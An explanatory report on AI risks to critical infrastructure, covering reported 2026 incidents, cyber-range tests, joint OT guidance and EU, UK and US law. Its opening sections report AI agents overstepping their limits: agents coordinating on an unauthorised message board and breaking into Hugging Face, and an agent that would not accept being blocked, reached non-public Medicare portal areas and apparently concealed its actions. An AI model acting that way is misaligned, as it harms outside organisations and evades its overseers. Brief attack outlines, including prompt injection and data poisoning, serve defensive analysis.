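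OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The two groups' analysis is the best outside evidence on the case, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July.

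CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour behind the intrusion back more than two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of it. The agents had also got into other outside systems. Information about the weeks before 7 July comes mainly from OpenAI.

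In OpenAI's second known case, in June 2026, the company gave an agent a much more ordinary task as part of an internal evaluation: finding statistics on health and medicine spending in Australia. When the agent met access restrictions, it looked for other routes and got into non-public parts of a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It also reportedly wrote files to an internal server. Robinson (2026), in *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, quotes the Australian prime minister as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that the agent also appeared to try to hide what it had done.

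| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the intrusion | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| Assigned task | Cybersecurity tests | Finding health spending statistics |
| When OpenAI recognised its role | 20 July | August |
| When the victim knew who was responsible | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Known reach | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems; other outside systems | Public and non-public files across several government systems; the agent interacted with four websites |
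| Known harm | Unauthorised access | Unauthorised access; OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and was told they had already been cancelled. The Australian agency that runs Medicare learned of the intrusion into its systems from OpenAI, 84 days after it happened. The statement that no patient records were involved also relies on OpenAI's review, and an investigation supported by Australia's signals intelligence agency was still under way in late September.

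### Tests on mock networks and written plans

Neither intrusion involved a power station or a waterworks, so evidence on what agents could do there comes from tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses cyber ranges, mock networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes one that imitates a company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and one that imitates an industrial control system, where it takes seven. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

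With the same computing budget, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the company network, and the newest completed 9.8. The best single attempt completed 22. The industrial range was much harder, and even the best models averaged fewer than 1.5 of its seven steps.

Models also got further when AISI let them compute for longer. The relationship was log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in computing C added roughly the same number of steps S:

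S ≈ a + b × log₁₀ C

AISI saw no sign of this levelling off. An attacker can therefore make some progress with money instead of skill, but each further step costs more than the last. To use invented numbers, if an agent completes 10 steps for $10 and 14 for $100, it would need $1,000 for 18 and more than $3 million for all 32. At that price, a criminal gang at OC3 on RAND's scale could not afford the complete attack, but a state operation at OC4 could. A better model would lower the price, and developers have released several since February 2026, so AISI's figures probably understate what current agents can do.

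Research published in October 2026 dealt more directly with power and water systems, but it tested only whether models could plan attacks. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a specific objective, such as interfering with water treatment. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports the results of 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan.

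| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The results vary too widely to be summarized as "AI can plan attacks on utilities." Frenos didn't name the models, so nobody else can check why three frontier models did so much worse than the leaders. The company also sells security to industrial operators. Its chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, said a more capable setup around the models might have improved their results. The foreign open-weight model's result matters even though it is far from the highest, because no developer can shut off an attacker who runs a downloaded model.

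A working plant would be harder to attack than either test suggests. Frenos supplied information that an attacker would first have to collect, and its models never had to carry out a plan. AISI's agents did carry out their attacks, but no defenders tried to remove them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Real plants have undocumented equipment, manual controls and staff who may notice an overflowing tank. But many small utilities have no security staff, and the AISI ranges may resemble them more than they do a large grid operator.

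An agent that fails on a test range can start again without harming anyone, but in a real plant even an unsuccessful attempt could interrupt a service, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic. This risk matters most with an agent that isn't trying to cause damage and has no reason to be careful with the equipment.

### Attackers without a motive

The earlier inequality assumes that an attacker weighs a benefit against a cost and a possible punishment. For an agent that nobody told to attack, the closest equivalent to a benefit is progress on its task, and the company running it pays for the computing. No court can imprison the agent, so the threat of punishment has no effect on it unless training has made it avoid punishable behaviour. The threat can still deter the company.

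Even if we know such an agent's task, we can't tell exactly what it is trying to do. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents in the Hugging Face case were looking for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the benchmark was scored. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. These accounts overlap, and Hugging Face would have been a target under any of them because it held material related to the benchmark.

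The four parts of a threat model still apply, but they need different entries:

| Part | Human attacker | Agent that nobody told to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Money, publicity, information or disruption | Finishing a task or scoring well on a test |
| Knowledge | Whatever the attacker has learned about the target | Broad knowledge of common software, plus what it finds by probing |
| Access | Bought, stolen or held as an insider | Tools and connections from the company running it, plus what it finds |
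| Resources | The attacker's own money and staff | The company's computing, possibly with hundreds of agents at once |

This puts systems at risk even if they offer little to a thief or an extortionist. An operator judging by motive would have considered a portal of health statistics an unlikely target, but it became one in June 2026 because it held numbers that an agent had been sent to find. Operators can't list every task someone might give an agent, but they can ask which of their systems hold information that outsiders often want, and what separates those systems from the ones that control equipment or store patient records.

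When assigning blame, it is reasonable to treat these incidents as accidents and not to call a faulty program an attacker. OpenAI itself described the Hugging Face intrusion as a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their developers intended, as much as a failure of security. The distinction is less useful to people defending a network, because most accidents don't involve a program that looks for another way in after being blocked. Safety engineers often estimate the chance that two safeguards fail together by treating the failures as independent, but an agent that tries one route after another will find the combination that fails, as a human intruder would.

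### Who answers for an agent

In both intrusions, OpenAI built the models, chose the tasks and ran the agents, so no other company could share much of the responsibility. OpenAI also had the best view of what was happening, because the company running an agent can read its instructions, its actions and often its written reasoning, while a victim sees unusual requests from an unfamiliar address.

Responsibility will be harder to divide when these roles belong to different organisations. Suppose a hospital uses a scheduling agent that a software firm built on another company's model, and the agent breaks into a neighbouring clinic's system to find a free appointment. The hospital chose the task and gave the agent its access. The software firm decided what the agent could do without asking for approval, and the model's developer trained the behaviour that caused the intrusion. Any of the three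 could have prevented it, but each could blame the other two.

If an outsider hijacks the hospital's agent through prompt injection, a human attacker is to blame, but the evidence points to the hospital because its own agent opened the records, using a valid account, during a task an employee had requested. The hospital can reconstruct what happened only if it has kept both the text the agent read and a list of its actions. Findlay Whitelaw of the security company Exabeam told Robinson that instructions alone can't be relied on, and that organisations need to see what an agent does and recognise quickly when it exceeds its authority.

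OpenAI's report on Hugging Face didn't settle which standards and controls the industry should adopt, according to advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). A deadline for telling victims would be one of the simpler standards to write. Most of the 84 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI found the intrusion, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. At least ten more days passed between the discovery in August and the notice on 10 September.

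## The 2025 joint guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It includes advice on how the organisations behind an AI system for industrial equipment can divide the work before anyone switches the system on. Otherwise, they can more easily blame one another if the system causes harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed.

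The voluntary guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The agencies use "safety" only for physical safety and "security" only for protecting information and computers.

### Four principles and a map of the plant

The agencies organise their advice under four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn.
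2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, and what it would mean for data, vendors and existing equipment.
3. Set up governance, so that it is clear who answers for the system and how the operator tests and audits it.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

Under the second principle, an operator should check whether an established tool would do the job before buying a newer, more complex one. In its announcement, NSA (2025) more bluntly advises integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. This may be the most useful advice for a small utility, since it won't have to protect a model it doesn't buy.

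The agencies use the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial site into levels, to show where a plant might use AI. The last column, which is not from the agencies, gives one way to attack each level.

| Level | What is there | What AI might do | A way to attack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Learn from their data | Falsify a reading |
| 1 | Local controllers such as PLCs | Run small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep the process in a safe state | Change the controller's memory |
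| 2 | SCADA systems and operators' screens | Spot early signs of a fault and alert staff | Hide an intrusion from the detector |
| 3 | Site-wide systems such as the historian | Predict maintenance and recommend actions | Poison the stored records |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Use language models and agents to improve workflows, or analyse plant and office data for threats | Send an agent hidden instructions |

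Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Outsiders can reach the upper levels most easily, since email arrives there, but errors at the lower levels cause physical harm sooner. Much of the advice is about keeping attackers who get into the upper levels from reaching the lower ones.

### What each protection stops

The agencies don't say which attacker each protection is meant to stop, but readers can work this out from how the attacks happen.

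In a push-based design, the plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back in. Where data must cross into business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfers and a staging area that the operator audits. These measures obstruct an intruder trying to move from the AI vendor or the utility's office to the controllers, as US agencies believe Volt Typhoon intended to do. They also keep a hijacked AI agent on the office network from operating the plant's valves.

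A push-based design still sends false readings out of the plant along with true ones, and it doesn't protect the copied data from theft. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place could help an attacker plan more precise damage. Network diagrams and equipment lists stay useful to an attacker for years. Pressure or voltage readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them for much longer.

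Human approval limits what an attacker can do after fooling or altering a model. The guidance advises operators to "limit" AI control without a human in the loop, which is weaker than Utility Dive's description of it as ensuring that a model can never take potentially dangerous actions without human oversight. If a model only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's usual process for approving changes. If it changes the controls itself, a problem can grow before anyone notices, so the agencies suggest defining points in advance at which a person has to step in. For example, a model might be allowed to adjust a pump's speed within a narrow range but need approval to go outside it, so an attacker who controlled the model could do only the damage possible within that range.

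Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, also argue for bounded autonomy. They propose four modes of oversight and match them to sectors by task complexity, risk and the severity of the consequences. They caution that AI systems can handle uncertainty that can be represented statistically, but struggle with cascading failures and crises that fall outside the assumptions used in training. An attacker may create such conditions on purpose.

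Approval gives little protection if the person sees the same false data as the model, as the radiologists did with altered scans. The agencies partly address this by advising operators to train staff to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses. Even if an attacker has falsified every reading on the network, an engineer standing next to a pump can still hear how it is running.

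The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. The operator should decide in advance how poor the model's output can get before the plant switches over. Extortion groups and anyone else who disables the model gain less if the plant can run without it. But an attacker could trigger the fallback, so the plant has to be able to run that way for longer than an hour or two.

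Approval and manual control both require people who know the plant. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for anyone to intervene in time. If a utility cuts its night shift to justify buying a model, it may be removing the people its fallback plan depends on.

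The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible but false answers. This rule also protects against prompt injection, since a malicious letter might mislead the office assistant but couldn't make it decide whether to open a relief valve. However, the rule doesn't cover the information people use to make those decisions, so a language model that summarises alarms for the person in charge could still leave out the important one.

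### A model for a generator

The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional operator that wants to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. It would need past sensor readings and maintenance records, software that can process large amounts of data almost immediately, and reliable predictions. The operator also requires protection for the data in storage and in transit, and a log of any access or change. Data collection can use at most 80 percent of the network's bandwidth, and false alarms must be rare and give staff enough context to act. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25 percent, maintenance costs fall by 15 percent and overall equipment effectiveness improves by 10 percent.

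The condition on false alarms is harder to meet than it looks. Elsewhere CISA and its partners advise comparing false alarms with how often real faults occur. The share of alarms that are correct is

d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

where b is the share of checks made when a fault is really developing, d is the chance that the model detects it, and f is the chance that it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company checks 50 generators once a day, which makes 18,250 checks a year, and that four of those checks coincide with a real fault. A model that catches all four but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other checks would raise about 182 false alarms, so only about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it could make no more than one false alarm in about 4,560 checks. Staff who get a false alarm every other day may stop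 looking, and an attacker might then not have to fool the model at all.

The example lists only the risk that the operator replaces equipment too early. It omits the risk that a generator breaks down without a warning, either because the model was wrong or because an intruder made the readings look normal. Erba and colleagues' concealment attacks on water systems were meant to make readings look normal.

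In a later example, the agencies explain how to monitor a predictive maintenance system that can read plant data but not change anything. They say the operator should log its inputs and outputs, test it with simulated attacks, control its network connections and use a statistical check to find unusual predictions. That check would probably catch a sudden surge in predicted breakdowns. It is less likely to catch a missing warning, because a prediction of normal operation is not unusual.

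The generator example names the people affected inside the operator's organisation, but it doesn't divide the work with outside companies. The agencies' advice on vendors, data and testing suggests roughly this division:

| Organisation | Work before the model goes into service |
|---|---|
| Operator | Decide whether AI is the right tool, control access to the sensor data, set limits for false alarms and fallback, train staff, and test the system away from the working generator |
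| AI developer | Help check the quality and integrity of the data, explain how it uses and stores them, and show that it audits the system's security |
| Equipment vendor | Disclose which AI features the generator or its controller contains, list their components, and explain whether they need an internet connection |
| Integrator | Agree its role with the others, connect the system only through approved routes, and check for delays and incompatible equipment |

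The integrator's row is mostly inference, because the agencies ask the operator to define the roles of the AI manufacturer, the OT supplier and any integrator or managed service provider, but say little about what the integrator should do. This is a weakness, because a push-based design depends on connections the integrator makes. If the integrator leaves a remote-access link open for its own convenience, the plant still has a standing inbound connection.

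The agencies also recommend that logs identify an AI system separately from staff and ordinary machines. With the hijacked hospital agent that uses an employee's account, an investigator could then at least tell that the agent, not the employee, had opened the records.

### What to get from a vendor in writing

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, and a utility may not know that it has bought any. The agencies therefore want operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to describe their AI features in detail, say where they host any models, and provide a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components. An operator can use this list to check whether its equipment contains a component with a newly discovered flaw, but not to find out whether a model was trained on poisoned data.

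CISA and its partners want AI vendors to tell customers about any sign that their systems can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Vendors already tend to report software vulnerabilities, but a model can behave dangerously without containing a flaw that a security update would fix. The agencies set no deadline for the notice, so an operator that wants one, such as 72 hours, has to write it into the contract.

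The contract should also let the operator turn AI features on and off, and state when this can be done. Without this clause, a utility that learned its model was hijacked or faulty might have to either keep running it or shut down the whole device. Operators should ask whether the product can work on site without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud, and whether the vendor will train models on their data. A vendor that uses customers' data to improve its product may resist limits on cloud access or training.

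The agencies warn that companies based abroad are subject to foreign laws and may have to follow government orders that conflict with a customer's interests, but they don't name any country. Read literally, the warning applies to a Dutch water company's American and Chinese suppliers alike, which is probably unavoidable in advice from seven governments. The US rule on connected cars, in contrast, names China and Russia and bans certain products. An operator following the joint guidance has to judge for itself which governments to worry about, and most utilities have no intelligence staff.

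### The Homeland Security framework

The joint guidance addresses the operator, so most of what it expects from vendors depends on the operator asking. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took a different approach in its "Roles and Responsibilities Framework", which it published in November 2024. This framework is also voluntary, but it addresses five groups directly. Baker McKenzie's *Setting the Standard* summarises their duties, some of which appear here:

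| Group | Examples of its duties |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers, control access, report vulnerabilities, watch for unusual activity |
| AI developers | Manage access to models, test for real-world risks, monitor for hostile use, support independent assessments |
| Infrastructure owners and operators | Secure existing IT, evaluate each use of AI, provide human oversight, plan for incidents, maintain backup systems |
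| Civil society | Help develop standards, support research, inform policymakers and the public |
| Public sector | Advance standards through law, support safe adoption, respond to emergencies |

Under the DHS framework, the cloud company holding the readings in the generator example should watch for intruders even if the operator never asked it to, and the model's developer should support outside assessments. The joint guidance is more useful when the operator has to decide how to connect the generator, the network and the model.

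The DHS framework followed a CISA analysis that divided AI risks to infrastructure into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation. The joint guidance deals mainly with the last two. A utility could follow all of the guidance's advice on models and still have a Siemens controller exposed to the internet, where an attacker could use an AI-written script to change its settings.

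DHS developed the framework under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, said at the launch that the framework "will endure". He expected the 23 members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board, who included leaders of top AI companies, to adopt it and persuade others to do the same. In March 2025, DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* abolished the board and the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which officials consulted infrastructure companies. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* traces the decision to an order Trump had issued the month before, in which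 he told officials to identify unnecessary committees.

DHS doesn't appear to have withdrawn the framework, though it no longer has the board that Mayorkas was counting on to spread it. A 2026 SC Media opinion column, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, still recommends the framework as a basis for shared expectations.

### Small utilities and large vendors

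The main objection to voluntary advice that relies on customers to press their suppliers is that a customer may have little leverage. A town's water utility can ask a multinational supplier for a component list, a way to turn AI off and a promise not to use the utility's data. The supplier can refuse and lose little if the town goes elsewhere, and the town may have no other supplier. Utility Dive adds that a utility without security staff may have nobody to object when executives want the latest technology.

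More guidance may not help. CSET's *Operationalizing AI Guidance* tries to make the "staggering volume" of existing material easier to use by setting out when to take each step and which teams should carry it out, but a utility with one IT employee doesn't have teams to divide the work among.

Small utilities could buy together. A vendor has a commercial reason to meet their demands if

N × m > F

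where N is the number of customers who would otherwise leave, m is the profit from each and F is the cost of changing the product. To use invented numbers, if each utility brings in $4,000 in profit and it costs $300,000 to make the AI features optional, the vendor has no reason to do it for one utility but would do it for 76. Many municipal electricity companies in the United States already buy power jointly, and a similar group could negotiate one contract and pay one specialist to check it. The drawback is that all its members might end up with the same product and share its weaknesses.

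The demands can also be shorter. The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* proposes minimum contract terms for public institutions under stress: a sheet describing the system's data and known limits, a log of its decisions, a rule naming who can pause or reverse them, and a plan for working when data or connections fail. These terms were not designed for utilities, but they cover several of the joint guidance's main points, and one person could check them. The institute warns that heavier requirements might leave only the largest vendors able to comply.

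Secure defaults would protect even utilities that make no demands of their vendors. A controller could arrive with its AI features turned off, work without an internet connection and have no shared password. The joint guidance encourages operators to demand products that are secure by design "where possible", but smaller operators may lack the bargaining power to do so unless large customers make the demand first. If a national grid company insists on an off switch, it may be cheaper for the vendor to include one in every unit than to make two versions.

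Regulation would remove the need to bargain, though a court challenge has already forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to drop a much simpler cybersecurity requirement for water systems. In MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, Sledjeski suggests how to prioritize protections if Congress regulates AI in infrastructure. In November 2026, an industry group made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security and includes measures to strengthen basic cybersecurity.

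Pendleton and colleagues want federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental organisations to act on their proposals before fixing the problems becomes too expensive. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They also think current investment in AI is strong enough to cover the cost of making it more resilient. The point about timing helps answer the objection, because a vendor still competing for its first customers has more reason to accept conditions than one whose equipment is already widely installed in pumping stations. But it also means that the towns with the least bargaining power have the least time to organise.

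No one seems to have published a count of how many operators follow the joint guidance or how many contracts contain the clauses it recommends. The available evidence is indirect and not encouraging. A year after the guidance appeared, Pendleton and colleagues found that adoption was still outpacing the safeguards. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, also argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they monitor the security of their plants, though he runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring.

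Small American utilities might turn to CISA for help, but the agency is reviewing its services while it rebuilds after staff cuts, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. In its October 2026 strategy, CISA promises to help operators modernise their OT and to issue guidance on supply-chain transparency, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*. A week later, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the new task force did not include CISA, and that experts expected its absence to make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

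## Duties set by law in the EU, the UK and the US

A legislature can require a large supplier to disclose what is in its equipment, which a town's water utility may lack the leverage to do. The European Union has set the most extensive duties of the three. Its AI Act covers models, its NIS2 directive covers the organisations that run essential services, and its Cyber Resilience Act covers the makers of connected hardware and software. The UK and the United States have concentrated on incident reporting, and neither country's main new measure was in force at the start of December 2026.

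### Which infrastructure models are high-risk

The AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer", and reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and its point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed. The Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

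For a water utility, the line probably falls like this:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure monitor that warns of a burst main | Yes |
| Model that sets the dose of disinfectant | Probably, because an error could make customers ill |
| Forecast of tomorrow's demand | Probably not |
| Detector used only to find intruders | No |
| Language model that summarises letters | No |

Because of the exclusion for cybersecurity, the AI Act's rules on resisting attacks would not apply to a detector like the one Erba and colleagues attacked if the utility used it only for security. They might apply if the same software were also sold to spot faults.

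A developer can also conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The developer must then document its reasons. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification in the summer of 2026, which should settle some borderline cases. Developers of high-risk infrastructure systems check their own compliance without involving an outside body.

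### Duties of the developer and the operator

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must make them resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance. "Where appropriate", this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The list closely matches the attacks in the research literature, and the duty also applies to developers that build on another company's model.

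Article 15 requires protections that suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", but it doesn't specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand. A developer could therefore plan for an amateur, OC1 on RAND's scale, where a regulator would expect OC3. Technical standards should fill in the detail, but European standards bodies fell behind schedule, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing a delay.

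Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the operator to follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The operator must also make sure that the input data it controls suit the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, the operator must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. The duty to keep intruders away from the sensors comes mainly from NIS2.

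Under Article 25, an operator becomes a developer if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A utility that bought a general-purpose language model for office work and then let it decide when pressure in a main was unsafe would take on all the developer's duties, including those in Article 15. The original developer would have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Retraining a pressure monitor on the utility's own records might count as a substantial modification, depending on how much the change affected the system and whether the developer had planned for it.

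Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers, setting out the information and access the developer needs. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. A developer can therefore be responsible for a poisoned open-source component even if the component's author had no duty under Article 25 to provide information or access. A company that breaks the rules for developers or operators can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

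### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this group. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce risks on a European scale, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. They must also protect the model and the computers that hold it, a duty that addresses the theft of weights that RAND studied. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including two days for an initial report of serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure.

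These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. They don't make the developer responsible for every system built on its model. If an email containing injected instructions misleads a utility's assistant, the model's developer may still have fully complied with Article 55, because no test covers every combination of tools and permissions that customers choose.

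Article 55 covers models on the EU market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. These duties may therefore not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model, which was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. That model got out of the laboratory during a test, whereas the exemption makes sense for models that stay there.

### Different rules for vehicles and medical devices

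Because the AI Act leaves cars to vehicle approval rules, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to software that reads road signs or drives a robotaxi. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Until then, the main security duties come from UN Regulation 155. Article 15 can apply directly to AI that manages traffic signals, because Annex III lists road traffic as a high-risk area.

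Medical devices that use AI must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as the EU's medical device regulations. An AI device is high-risk if those regulations require an independent body to check it, as they do for most software that helps with diagnosis. The maker can combine the tests and documents that the two sets of rules require. A hospital model that sorts emergency patients by urgency is also high-risk under Annex III. A model that drafts discharge letters may not be high-risk by either route. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices more like cars, so that Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. The proposal doesn't seem to have become law.

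### Dates after the July 2026 amendment

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems under Annex III, including those in critical infrastructure, now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change. The amendment also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick.

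| Date | What begins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | A large language model behind an office assistant |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act | The maker of a PLC learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems | A pressure monitor in a water network |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | A new PLC must be secure by design |
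| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | A model that reads CT scans |

A system put on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply to its type generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Because utilities keep equipment for decades, a pressure monitor sold in November 2027 could run well into the 2030s without ever having to meet Article 15.

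### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's NIS2 directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. They must manage the risks to their networks, control access, plan how to keep working during an attack and consider the security of their direct suppliers. Senior managers have to approve these measures and can be liable for failures. These duties cover a machine learning model that helps run the service, although the directive doesn't single out machine learning. For the largest operators in the most critical sectors, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

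Under the EU's NIS2 directive, an operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident can be significant before it interrupts anything if it could cause severe disruption, so pre-positioning like Volt Typhoon's could qualify. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but many missed the deadline, so an operator's exact duties still depend on the country.

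The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the products operators buy, including most hardware and software that can connect to a network, such as PLCs and on-site monitoring software. It generally excludes cars and medical devices because they have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). The reports go simultaneously to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which runs the reporting platform. Companies had previously disclosed flaws mostly by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

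The deadlines are again 24 and 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident. The reporting duty also covers products sold before it began. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of new products must also design them securely, ship them with secure settings and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. These requirements would address several weaknesses that attackers have used against Siemens controllers, such as default passwords, but not in equipment already installed.

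### A poisoned model at a water utility

An invented incident shows how these laws fit together. In January 2028 a supplier sells a pressure monitor to a water utility that serves 300,000 people. Before the sale, an intruder in the supplier's archive had relabelled records of a sticking valve as normal. On 6 March a valve sticks, the monitor's model reports nothing unusual, and a main bursts. About 40,000 people lose water for two days, and contaminated water puts 12 people in hospital.

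| Date | What happens | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | The main bursts | The utility restores supply; it may have no NIS2 report to make, because a burst pipe alone isn't a security incident |
| 10 March | An engineer sees that the raw readings showed the fault | The utility stops using the model and tells the supplier and the AI authority |
| 20 March | The supplier finds the altered records and tells the utility | The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines start for both |
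| 21 March | | Early warnings due: the utility's under NIS2, the supplier's under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 23 March | | Fuller notifications due from both |
| 25 March | | Last day for the supplier's report under the AI Act, 15 days after the link to the model came to light |
| 23 April | | Final reports due from both |

The supplier must also warn its other customers. Together, the two organisations send roughly ten notices about one valve, to different authorities and on different forms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for many such reports. The multiple deadlines are tedious, but a bigger weakness is that most of them depend on somebody suspecting an attack. The first security report comes two weeks after the burst, and there might have been no report if the engineer had mistaken the missed warning for an ordinary model error.

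The supplier and the utility both have a duty to detect the problem, but each has only part of the evidence. The supplier holds the training records, and Article 15 requires it to guard against poisoning. The utility holds the pressure readings and has to monitor the model in use. Neither law requires the utility to see the training data or the supplier to see the live readings, so whether anyone can compare them depends on the contract.

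Responsibility for repairs is clearer. The supplier has to correct, disable or withdraw the model, and the utility has to mend the pipe and run the network without the monitor in the meantime. But the model may also have missed sticking valves elsewhere. The supplier must tell customers about this risk, but no rule clearly assigns the duty to inspect those valves or pay for the inspection. In practice the utility would have to inspect them, since it can't leave them unchecked.

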